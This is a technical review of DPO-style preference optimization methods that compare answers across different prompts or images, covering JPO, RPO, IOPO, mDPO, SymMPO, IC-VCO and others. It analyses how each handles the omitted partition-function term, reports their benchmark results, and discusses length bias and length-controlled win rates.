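Several teams have trained language models on comparisons between answers to different prompts. The derivations show what ordinary DPO omits from such comparisons, but not how much the omission worsens the results of real training runs.

### Judging two answers to two prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, first checked whether people can compare answers to different prompts. They used Reddit posts with two summaries each and questions to an assistant with two replies each. Judges first compared the two answers to each prompt. The team then picked one answer per prompt at random, paired it with an answer to another prompt, and had judges compare those too. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged 2,000 comparisons, and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged about 50,000.

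In one pair, each answer had already lost to another answer to its own prompt. The first answer was to a question about a dog that scratches but has no fleas, and it suggests dry skin as the cause and a good bath as the remedy. The second was to a request for a chili recipe, and in it the assistant says it has no experience in cooking. The human judge preferred the advice about the dog because it at least answered the question.

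People agreed with each other somewhat less often when comparing answers to different prompts than when comparing answers to the same prompt. Agreement was 62% across prompts and 69% within them for summaries, and 68.8% and 70.1% for assistant replies. When both answers had won their same-prompt comparisons, or both had lost, judges preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, judges did not favor the earlier winner in 48% of cases. These included the 19% of cases where they preferred the earlier loser, and most of the others were ties.

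Bansal and colleagues conclude that preferences depend on what people are comparing. They may be right, but a fixed reward scale would also produce reversals, since the preferred answer in a poor pair can be worse than the rejected answer in a good pair. Some of the 48% must also be noise, given how often two annotators disagreed. GPT-3.5's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the answers.

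GPT-3.5 was told to pick the response that better answered the instruction it was written for. This wording could lead judges to allow for the difficulty of each prompt, as in the regret model. If they did so fully, the residual term would be unnecessary, but the study did not measure whether they did.

### A loss that also scores the prompt

The training method, joint preference optimization (JPO), replaces the probability of the answer given the prompt with the probability of both together. The score of a prompt–answer pair then has two parts:

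$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x,y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x,y)}=\hat r_\theta(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

The first part is the ordinary implicit reward. The second measures how much more likely the policy is than the reference model to write the prompt. Bansal and colleagues call it a correction factor and show that it cancels when the prompts are the same. They don't derive it from a reward objective, and their loss doesn't include Z(x).

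Such a derivation exists, however. Imagine a policy that writes the prompt as well as the answer, with a penalty for drift on the two together. Its optimum has a single constant Z for all prompts, which cancels in every comparison. Adding up the probabilities of all answers to one prompt gives

$$\pi^*(x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\frac{Z(x)}{Z}$$

At the optimum, the second part of the score is therefore β log Z(x) − β log Z, and its difference between two prompts is the residual term. In the earlier example, suppose the reference model is equally likely to write the toast prompt and the burn prompt. The optimal probabilities are 0.752 and 0.248, and the difference between their logarithms is the missing 1.109. An ordinary DPO policy cannot represent this constant, but JPO can represent it in the probability of the prompt. The drawback is that the model becomes more likely to generate high-value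 prompts, which matters little if users write the prompts.

Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on GPT-3.5's labels and had GPT-3.5 compare the trained models' answers with the datasets' own answers on 500 new prompts. The win rates are averages over three training runs and three sampling temperatures. KTO, one of the baselines, learns from single answers labeled good or bad.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Assistant replies |
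|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO, same-prompt labels | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| JPO, same-prompt and cross-prompt labels | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO had about twice as many labels as DPO, but the extra labels do not explain its lead. On the summaries, an even mix of same-prompt and cross-prompt labels, with the same total as DPO's, scored 71.9%, and cross-prompt labels alone scored 71.7%. Cross-prompt labels with the JPO loss therefore worked better than a similar number of same-prompt labels with DPO. KTO came almost as close without any cross-prompt judgments. No version used the cross-prompt labels without the prompt term, so the experiment doesn't isolate that term's effect.

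In another run that also used no cross-prompt judgments, Bansal and colleagues took chosen and rejected responses from UltraFeedback and assumed that a chosen response to one prompt beats a rejected response to another. Their own judges had failed to support that assumption almost half the time. JPO still scored 1.8 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, after a correction for length.

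### Every winner against every loser

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO), built a whole method on the same assumption. Within a training batch, RPO compares each chosen response with every rejected one, so M pairs yield M² comparisons. For a question about photosynthesis, for example, a poor answer about why plants need sunlight serves as a second negative example. The score for chosen response i and rejected response j is

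$$s_{ij}=\omega_{ij}\big[\hat r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-\hat r_\theta(x_j,y_{l,j})\big],\qquad \omega_{ij}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

and the loss is the average of −log σ(s_ij). The distance d_ij measures how much two prompts differ in meaning, according to a sentence-embedding model, and a low τ concentrates the weight on similar prompts.

The derivation starts with both prompts' partition functions, Z, and then drops them. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts should have similar values of Z, and that a small weight shrinks the error when the prompts are dissimilar. But the weight multiplies the entire comparison, so it shrinks the signal by the same factor as the error. For the charming toast and the sound advice, the implicit reward difference of −0.109 has the wrong sign, and no positive weight can correct it. The appendix that works out the correction also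 uses Z where it should use log Z. Yin and colleagues list the constant-Z assumption among the method's limitations and suggest that a neural network could estimate Z for each prompt.

Prompts with similar meanings can also have different values of Z(x). In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) had Llama 3 8B answer 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts several times each and scored the answers with a reward model. The best answers scored higher for high-quality prompts than for vague or incomplete ones, and so did the worst answers. Rewriting weak prompts raised the scores, and human evaluators found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original intent. The inference about Z(x) assumes that the reward model's scale is comparable across prompts.

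Yin and colleagues compared weighting schemes on Mistral 7B, trained on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 judged the models' replies against the preferred replies in the test set.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| RPO, all comparisons weighted equally | 68.4% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on the same prompt | 69.9% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, unpaired data | 75.0% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, paired data | 78.5% |

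"Relative Preference Optimization" (RPO) concludes that only related prompts provide useful contrasts. The amount of training data was the same throughout, so extra data cannot explain the differences. But the test had only 256 prompts, and the best version of RPO beat DPO by 16 prompts.

The weights also fit poorly with the explanation that unrelated contrasts were the problem. Each row of comparisons covered a batch of eight prompts, with a τ of 0.5. If the other seven prompts are unrelated, with a distance of 1, the same-prompt comparison has a weight of 0.51 and the others have 0.07 each. Cross-prompt comparisons then have 49% of the total weight, and would have more if some of the prompts were related. In the version that fixes the same-prompt weight at 80%, they have only 20%, so unrelated contrasts should have hurt it less, yet it did worse than DPO.

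The weights also act like a smaller beta. DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as beta fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the smallest value in the comparison, so DPO might gain some of RPO's advantage from a lower beta.

The unpaired version is the most severe test of leaving out Z(x), because it shuffles chosen and rejected responses separately, so nearly all comparisons are between different prompts. It beat DPO with Llama 2 13B (70.3% against 63.3%) and with Mistral 7B on both dialogue and summaries, but lost with Llama 2 7B (61.3% against 63.7%). None of the versions estimated Z(x), so it is unknown whether including it would have helped.

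### Two prompts whose constants cancel

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, wanted models to pay closer attention to instructions with many constraints. Their method, input-output preference optimization, uses two prompts that differ in a few constraints, x₁ and x₂, with a matching answer to each, y₁ and y₂. The loss compares the two matched combinations with the two mismatched ones:

$$\big[r(x_1,y_1)+r(x_2,y_2)\big]-\big[r(x_1,y_2)+r(x_2,y_1)\big]$$

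Each bracket contains β log Z(x₁) + β log Z(x₂), so these constants cancel exactly. Regrouping the same four terms gives m₁ + m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the ordinary DPO margins between the two answers at each prompt. IOPO's loss is therefore −log σ(m₁ + m₂), while DPO on the same two pairs would use −log σ(m₁) − log σ(m₂). Comparing one answer under two prompts, which Zhang and colleagues call input preference, adds no new terms.

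The methods differ in how strongly they weight each pair. If m₁ is 4 and m₂ is −1, the policy ranks the answers to x₂ in the wrong order. DPO gives that pair a weight of 0.73, but IOPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.05 because the large margin at x₁ offsets the negative margin at x₂.

Zhang and colleagues built TRACE, a set of about 119,000 training instructions with an average of 4.4 constraints each. To create the second prompt, Qwen2 72B added, removed or revised constraints until the first answer no longer complied. Two ablations used the same four combinations of prompt and answer as IOPO. One compared only different answers to the same prompt. The other compared only the same answer under different prompts, which leaves β log Z(x₁)/Z(x₂) in the comparison. These are average scores over the eight measures from four benchmarks:

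| Training | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on its own data | 63.9 | 69.5 |
| IOPO data, same-prompt comparisons only | 65.2 | 70.6 |
| IOPO data, cross-prompt comparisons only | 64.6 | 70.7 |
| Full IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 |

The two ablations come closest to isolating the effect of the residual term, and their scores are nearly equal. But omitting the term should do less harm here than in most settings. The prompts differ in only a few constraints, so their values of Z should be close. The cross-prompt version also uses both answers, and the omitted term has opposite signs for y₁ and y₂, so the errors partly cancel. In addition, the two ablations train the model on different contrasts, which could hide any harm from omitting the term.

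A version that uses less memory keeps only 2r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁). The constants no longer cancel, leaving β log Z(x₁)/Z(x₂). On average, this version scored 0.48 points below full IOPO and 2.03 above DPO. Since it also drops the combination of x₂ and y₂, the small decline from full IOPO can't be attributed to the residual term.

Zhang and colleagues also trained DPO on the same two pairs, with the same number of tokens, and it still performed worse than IOPO. Because the two losses contain the same margins, IOPO's advantage must come from combining those margins in one sigmoid or from the training settings, not from additional information about the prompts.

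### Reversing the label when the prompt changes

A model can also learn how preferences depend on the prompt without comparisons across prompts. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) changes the prompt to suit one response. Suppose a prompt has six constraints, and one response satisfies only A, B and C while another satisfies only D, E and F, so they tie. Reversing D, E and F in the prompt makes the first response satisfy all six constraints and the second violate all six. Both responses are then answers to the modified prompt, so Z(x) cancels as usual.

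Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (BPS), apply a similar idea to a model's own near misses. In one example, the prompt asks in Ukrainian-only format which country has the world's largest clock, and the model coherently describes the world's largest country, Russia. BPS creates two training pairs:

1. Under the original prompt, a corrected response beats the failed one.
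2. Under a new "achieved prompt", which asks for what the model actually delivered, the failed response beats the corrected one.

These are the same four combinations that IOPO uses, but BPS trains on them with ordinary DPO, one prompt at a time. Wang and colleagues obtained 1,443 pairs of the first kind and 282 of the second from 2,000 seed prompts. The student model was Qwen3 4B, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and checked the achieved prompts.

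To test what the model had learned, they took 146 new cases and checked whether its implicit rewards, divided by length, put the right response first under each prompt:

| Training data | Correct under original prompt | Correct under achieved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original-prompt pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicates of those pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically reversed constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
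| Plus 282 achieved-prompt pairs (BPS) | 100.0% | 62.3% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 6.8% means that the model had learned to reject the failed response even where it was the better answer. Both responses in each training pair answered the same prompt, so no constant was missing from the comparison. Training on some prompts still affected the results on others, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. A poor result across prompts could therefore have a cause other than the residual term.

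The duplicates rule out extra training pairs as the cause of the improvement. The improvement also appeared across three training runs, with averages of 8.0% and 65.5%, and on cases written by another model, Kimi K2.6. In a blind audit of 200 cases, a majority of the human raters agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time. But the average margin under the achieved prompts rose only from −0.349 to 0.011, so on average the model barely prefers the right response under those prompts. Because these margins are length-normalized, a few of the rankings could differ from those based on summed log-ratios.

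A shuffled control kept the reversed labels but assigned the achieved prompts to the wrong pairs. On the third turn of Multi-IF, a test of multilingual conversations, the untrained model scored 69.5, and training on original-prompt pairs alone lowered this to 66.1. The score was 68.3 with the shuffled pairs, 69.3 with mechanical reversal and 70.5 with BPS. Labels that sometimes favor the failed responses are therefore enough for some of the recovery, even when the prompts are mismatched.

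On IFBench, a test of precise instruction following, the model trained on shuffled pairs scored 33.2 and the one trained with mechanical reversal scored 32.6, both below the untrained model's 33.6. The model trained with BPS scored 35.5, but an earlier checkpoint trained only on original-prompt pairs had scored 36.2. Wang and colleagues also adapted the method to function calls, where an argument that is wrong for one request can be right for a similar one. Accuracy under the achieved prompts rose from 75.9% to 82.4%.

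### Useful without the derivation?

A loss can improve a model without following from the regularized reward objective. On this view, training only has to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. Yin and colleagues support cross-prompt comparisons by analogy with people, who learn by comparing successes with failures at related tasks. Bansal and colleagues point out that such comparisons make more use of existing answers, which helps in languages where it is hard to collect several answers to one prompt. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of pairs as another design variable for separate reward models, and test such designs in more than 12,000 experimental setups.

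The win rates mostly support this. Unpaired RPO and the cross-prompt version of IOPO both leave out the residual term and did about as well as same-prompt training. RPO with equal weighting did worse, so not every contrast helps, but the difference was only ten of 256 test prompts.

The omission did so little damage partly because of how these studies made their labels. RPO and IOPO always put answers that are right for their prompts on the winning side and answers that are wrong for their prompts on the losing side, so the missing term changes the size of each training step but not which answer the step favors. In the toast example, the harm came from a label that put sound medical advice, the best answer to its prompt, on the losing side. Such labels arise when judges compare answers across prompts, as in the 19% of cases where Bansal and colleagues' judges preferred an earlier loser to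 an earlier winner. JPO is the only one of these losses tested on labels of that kind, and its prompt term can supply the missing constant.

A model trained with RPO may write better replies while its implicit rewards still rank answers to different prompts incorrectly, and win rates would not show this. Training on Bansal and colleagues' cross-prompt labels with and without the prompt term, then checking the implicit rewards against new human judgments, would address both questions.

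## Experiments that compare one answer under two images

Vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt, often describe things that are not in the image. A common remedy is to train them with DPO on pairs in which the chosen response describes the image correctly and the rejected one contains a hallucination. Both responses in a pair share the same image and question, so the partition function cancels. But if the rejected responses also differ in style, the model can learn to tell them from the chosen ones by wording alone.

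In 2024, before introducing mDPO, Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. They tested both versions on MMHal-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 96 questions about photographs. The version trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better.

### One answer, one damaged image

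mDPO adds a comparison that the wording cannot settle, because the answer is the same on both sides:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(m',x,y_w)\big)$$

Here m is the true image, m′ is a random crop of less than 20% of it, and r̂ is the implicit reward. If training changes the answer's probability by the same factor under both images, the difference between the two rewards is zero and the loss stays at log 2, about 0.69. To lower the loss, training has to raise the answer's probability more under the true image than under the crop.

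The full objective adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with an anchor term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,x,y_w)-\delta\big)$$

Wang and colleagues set δ to zero. The anchor counteracts DPO's tendency to make even the chosen response less likely. It contains a single implicit reward, so the partition function does not cancel. But an implicit reward is the response's reward minus the value of its context, so the anchor amounts to assuming that the chosen response's reward is higher than that value, which is plausible for a good response.

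These were the results for Bunny. MMHal-Bench scores range from 0 to 6, and Object HalBench measures how many detailed image descriptions mention objects that are not in the image.

| Training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| mDPO | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| mDPO without the image contrast | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
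| mDPO without the anchor | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |

mDPO's largest gain over DPO was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. With LLaVA-1.5 7B, a larger model, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 49.0% after DPO and 35.7% after mDPO. Some of the decline in hallucination may come from the models saying less. On AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, Bunny's descriptions covered 74.1% of the objects in the images after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO.

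The choice of the second image mattered too. When Wang and colleagues replaced the crop with a random image, the Object HalBench rate was 40.7%, about the same as with no image contrast, although the MMHal-Bench score was still 2.81. They think random images are too easy to tell apart from the true one.

### What the image contrast leaves out

Liu and colleagues, who developed SymMPO, and Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) object that the two images have different partition functions. The image contrast therefore omits the residual term c = β log Z(m, x)/Z(m′, x). In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng and colleagues describe this term as an offset that shifts the decision boundary arbitrarily for each training pair.

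The gradient that Liu and colleagues derive suggests a milder problem. The omission changes the size of each training step but not its direction, because the label always favors the correct side (here, the true image), as it does in RPO's comparisons between prompts.

For damaged images, c is probably positive. A model given only a small crop will often make up the rest, so few of its likely answers are good and the value of the context is low. mDPO would then give these pairs more weight than the derivation justifies. But c could be near zero if judges approve of "I can't tell from this picture" and the model readily gives that answer.

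The image contrast has another weakness that would remain even if the two partition functions were equal. Just as same-prompt comparisons cannot detect a prompt-only shift, comparing images for one answer cannot detect an amount added to that answer's reward under every image. A habit of language, such as calling every banana yellow, is an addition of this kind. Take two photographs of dogs and two captions, with these implicit rewards:

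| | "A brown dog" | "A black dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a brown dog | 1 | 2 |
| Photo of a black dog | 0 | 3 |

Each caption's implicit reward is one point higher under its own photograph than under the other, so both image contrasts are correct. But for the photograph of the brown dog, training has favored the wrong caption. Image contrasts therefore cannot replace comparisons between answers, and it makes sense that mDPO uses both.

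### Two answers under each image

SymMPO gives the second image a correct answer of its own, y′, and compares both answers under each image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,x,y)-\hat r_\theta(m,x,y')\big)-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m',x,y')-\hat r_\theta(m',x,y)\big)$$

Each subtraction compares two answers in the same context, so both partition functions cancel. Training on this loss still encourages the model to use the image. If the log-ratios did not depend on the image, the two margins would be equal and opposite, and the loss could not fall below 2 log 2, or about 1.39. Regrouping the terms, as IOPO does for text prompts, shows that the two margins have the same sum as the two image contrasts built from the same images and answers.

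For the second image, Liu and colleagues used the first image's nearest neighbor in the dataset according to CLIP, a model that measures image similarity. One model captioned the images, and another used the captions to separate correct from incorrect claims and write the answers. SymMPO also includes ordinary DPO with separately written rejected responses, an anchor for each correct answer, and a penalty on the squared difference between the two margins. Z also cancels in the penalty, but the penalty adds the assumption that the correct answer should lead by the same amount under both images.

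Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-prompt pairs with the same settings:

| Model and method | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | AMBER accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DPO | 49.0% | 71.3% | 40.2% | 12.9% |
| 7B, mDPO | 50.0% | 80.6% | 42.8% | 19.9% |
| 7B, SymMPO | 42.7% | 82.6% | 44.3% | 19.5% |
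| 13B, DPO | 45.8% | 69.2% | 39.5% | 15.4% |
| 13B, mDPO | 43.8% | 83.8% | 39.9% | 20.9% |
| 13B, SymMPO | 39.6% | 84.9% | 44.6% | 20.4% |

SymMPO did better than mDPO in every column, but MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so its lead there is seven answers for the smaller model and four for the larger one. SymMPO was also trained with more information, because mDPO has no correct answer for the second image.

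Plain DPO beat both methods on Object HalBench. Liu and colleagues suspect their training data caused this, since the captions used to make the answers tend to miss fine details. But DPO learned from answers made in the same way, so the data could explain the gap only if the extra terms amplified the errors. DPO may also have scored better because its descriptions mentioned fewer objects, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many real objects the descriptions covered.

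In ablations on the smaller model, removing the paired loss raised the MMHal-Bench hallucination rate from 42.7% to 50.0%, the same as mDPO's. Removing the margin penalty raised it to 54.2%, and removing the anchor raised it to 59.4%, which is higher than the untrained model's 56.2%. So on this benchmark, the paired loss, which addresses the objection about partition functions, mattered least of the three. Liu and colleagues did not test a version of SymMPO with mDPO's image contrast in place of the paired loss, which would have isolated the effect of that change.

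The experiments used crops, noisy copies, synthetic pictures and plain black squares as the second image. SymMPO beat mDPO with every kind except the black squares. SymMPO has a handicap there, because it needs a correct answer to a question about a picture that shows nothing. This may explain the exception, even though one might expect the missing constant to do the most damage with black squares, which differ from a photograph about as much as an image can.

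### Both images in one context

Deng and colleagues place the two images side by side in one context, M = [m, m′], and add an instruction to the prompt, such as "respond based on the first image". Their method, in-context visual contrastive optimization (IC-VCO), then compares the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(M,\hat x,y)-\hat r_\theta(M,\hat x,y')\big)$$

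The extended prompt x̂ names the target image. In a second loss, the prompt names the other image and the preferred and rejected answers are swapped. Within each loss, both answers are scored given the same images and instruction, so Z(M, x̂) cancels. Like SymMPO, this is ordinary DPO with carefully chosen answers, except that the model is given both images when it scores each answer.

Users normally show a model one image at a time, so IC-VCO also trains on single images with DPO. A distillation term pulls the single-image preference toward the two-image preference when the two-image preference is correct and more confident. This is reasonable because each preference comes from a comparison within one context, and an irrelevant second image should not change which answer is better. IC-VCO also includes anchors.

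Deng and colleagues also made new training data by having an image editor change one detail in an image, such as an object's color, and rewriting the answer to match. Earlier methods often used synthetic images that differ from the original in style and background. The 19,453 edited images had an average CLIP similarity of 94.7 to their originals, compared with 72.9 for the synthetic ones.

On edited data, all methods compared two answers under a single image by scoring only the words that differ between them. This reintroduces the problem of selected tokens, because the skipped words can have different log-ratios in the two answers.

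The following scores are averages over five benchmarks for two open models, LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B. The methods V-DPO and S-VCO also contrast images without correcting for Z.

| Method | Interleave, synthetic images | Interleave, edited images | OneVision, synthetic images | OneVision, edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.14 | 59.14 | 62.46 | 62.46 |
| DPO | 60.32 | 60.40 | 64.97 | 66.08 |
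| V-DPO | 60.15 | 60.38 | 65.08 | 66.31 |
| S-VCO | 60.81 | 61.41 | 66.00 | 66.34 |
| mDPO | 61.64 | 62.02 | 65.70 | 66.24 |
| SymMPO | 61.50 | 62.11 | 65.88 | 66.13 |
| IC-VCO | 62.83 | 63.35 | 66.26 | 66.82 |

IC-VCO has the highest average in all four columns. SymMPO and mDPO are within 0.2 points of each other in every column, and each leads in two. SymMPO's advantage over mDPO disappeared here, even though its partition functions cancel and those in mDPO's image contrast do not. However, Deng and colleagues did not test the full SymMPO method, because its separate DPO term needs additional rejected responses and they left it out.

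Plain DPO in this experiment appears to use the same comparisons as SymMPO's paired loss, because the data contain no other rejected answers. If so, SymMPO's anchor and margin penalty account for its lead of 0.05 to 1.71 points over DPO.

Z cancels in both IC-VCO and SymMPO, so IC-VCO's lead over SymMPO also needs another explanation. The lead may come from practice with several images, since IC-VCO was the only method that trained on two images at once, and its preliminary fine-tuning also included such examples. Many questions in BLINK, a test of visual perception, show several images. BLINK accounts for about two thirds of IC-VCO's lead over the best alternative on Interleave. On OneVision, it accounts for the whole lead with synthetic images and just under a third with edited ones.

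Deng and colleagues ran ablations on Interleave with edited images, where the full method scores 63.35:

| Version of IC-VCO | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the token mask | 63.10 |
| Without distillation | 63.04 |
| Without the single-image losses | 62.69 |
| Without the anchors | 61.15 |

As with SymMPO, removing the anchors hurt performance most. The table has no version without the two-image losses. The closest substitute is SymMPO, which compares the same answers under single images with an anchor and scored 62.11. The data also mattered about as much as the losses. On OneVision, switching from synthetic to edited images raised plain DPO by 1.11 points, about twice IC-VCO's lead over mDPO there.

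### Regrouping the same scores

Deng and colleagues also tested the mismatch more directly. With single images, they replaced comparisons between answers with comparisons between images, which lowered the average score by 1.97 points on synthetic data and 0.56 on edited data. They then made a similar change to the two-image loss, comparing one answer under the instructions for the first and second images. The changed loss uses the same four log-ratios but subtracts them in a different order, so the constants no longer cancel. This also lowered the score, though by less.

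The pattern fits the objection. Edited images resemble their originals more closely than synthetic ones do, so their partition functions should be closer to those of the originals, and changing an instruction should matter less than changing an image. However, the regrouping also introduces the blind spot from the example with the dogs, because no comparison trains the model to pick the right answer for a given image. The benchmarks require the model to do this, so scores would probably fall even if all the partition functions were equal.

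A cleaner experiment would add an estimate of the missing term to mDPO and check whether the model improves. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues did this. Deng and colleagues consider the term difficult to estimate because the reward is implicit and Z depends on the policy, whereas Liu and colleagues treat Z as a constant. The two descriptions refer to different rewards. Z is constant for a fixed true reward, but for the policy's own implicit reward it is always 1, so the residual term is always zero and calculating it would be uninformative. The experiment therefore needs a separate reward model whose scores are comparable across images.

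With such a model, one could sample N answers from the reference model under each image and estimate each value as

$$\beta\log Z(m,x)\approx\beta\log\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{r(m,x,y_i)/\beta}$$

At mDPO's beta of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's contribution by about 22,000. The sample with the highest reward would therefore dominate the estimate, which could miss high-reward answers that the reference model rarely writes. An experiment that needs less computation would add random offsets to mDPO's image contrasts and measure how large they must be to do harm. If offsets of a realistic size make no difference, the missing constant probably matters little.

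### Methods that keep the uncorrected contrast

Several later methods use mDPO's image contrast unchanged. *CHiP* (Fu, Huangfu and colleagues, 2025) combined it with DPO and two finer comparisons of the answers, one that gives more weight to the changed segments and one at the level of tokens. The second image was made by adding noise to the first in 500 small steps. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.6 7B had a hallucination rate of 14.1% before training, 11.0% after DPO and 4.9% after CHiP. Without the image contrast, CHiP's rate was 9.2%, so the contrast helped considerably even though it was uncorrected.

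Its benefit again depended on the second image:

| Second image | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 4.9% |
| Crop | 5.8% |
| Rotated copy | 7.8% |
| Black | 9.4% |
| Random image | 10.9% |

Using black or random images for the contrast did no better than leaving the contrast out. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the model telling such images from the original too easily to learn much from them. A larger residual term would produce a similar pattern, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

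Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, rank the true image above three others at once with the Plackett–Luce model. They note that Z cancels when several answers share a prompt, then apply the formula to several images, where each has its own Z. Their method, MISP-DPO, selects images that differ from the original in varied ways. These are its MMHal-Bench hallucination rates:

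| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.5% | 11.5% | 18.8% |
| mDPO | 49.8% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| CHiP | 34.0% | 13.8% | 16.0% |
| Three random images | 36.5% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3% | 11.5% | 13.5% |

MISP-DPO also had the highest average over five benchmarks with all three models, while mDPO and CHiP averaged lower than plain DPO. But Li and colleagues ran mDPO and CHiP with the settings from their original papers, including a different beta for mDPO and a different learning rate for CHiP, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the losses. The version with random images is a better control. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, using three carefully selected images raised the average relative to DPO, while using three random ones lowered it, although both versions omit the residual terms.

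In *PEA-DPO*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the image contrast but drop the reference model and the sigmoid. They mask 9% of an image in 30 random ways and use the version that CLIP rates as least similar to the original. The loss for the image contrast is

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\gamma_m-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m',x)}{|y_w|}\right)$$

Both sides contain the same answer, so dividing by its length does not favor long or short answers within the comparison. The size of the margin does not affect the weight of the training step as long as the margin is below the target γ_m. In this loss, a missing offset could therefore change only the point at which a pair stops contributing. Feng and colleagues set the target to 4.5, so a pair stops contributing only when the true image makes the average token about 90 times as likely as the masked image does.

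Training LLaVA-1.5 7B this way cut its hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 53.6% to 4.3%. The best competing method, which used the same preference data, had a rate of 10.3%. The share of objects covered by the model's descriptions on AMBER fell slightly, from 51.0% to 46.7%. Removing the image contrast lowered the MMHal-Bench score from 3.02 to 2.81, while removing the comparison between answers lowered it to 2.44.

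## Experiments on length bias and its corrections

Although Z(x) cancels within each preference pair, models trained with DPO often write much longer answers than those in the pairs. Some researchers attribute this to labels that favor long answers, and others to the loss, which sums log-ratios over all the tokens in an answer.

### Answers twice as long as the data

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, the chosen replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Despite these small gaps, the trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and they were longer when beta was smaller.

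R-DPO is meant to correct length bias with a term that comes from subtracting α from the reward for every token in an answer. With α set to 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries, the models' answers were only slightly longer than those of the fine-tuned model they started from.

GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the data. The penalty did not significantly change the win rates on either task, but it helped when average answer length was held equal. Penalized models with smaller betas wrote answers of the same average length as the unpenalized model with a beta of 0.5, and their win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. This gain can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the smaller betas also let these models move further from the reference model.

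On the dialogue data, ordinary DPO almost doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalized model kept improving for two epochs. It ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers about half as long, and less than 40% of the drift from the reference model. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO's early peak is largely due to GPT-4's bias toward long answers.

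They attribute the growth in length to how the implicit reward behaves outside the training data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's chosen and rejected responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the trained models' own answers.

Some of that correlation would appear even in a model with no preference for length. When a policy samples its own answer, each token adds, on average, the KL divergence at that point to the log-ratio. This divergence is never negative, so the total tends to grow with the number of tokens. The regression also combines answers to different prompts, whose implicit rewards omit different values of β log Z(x). Comparing short and long answers to the same prompt would be a fairer test.

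### Judges and length-controlled win rates

Language models that act as judges tend to favor long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful information.

AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate as well as the raw one. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the win rate the regression predicts when that difference is zero.

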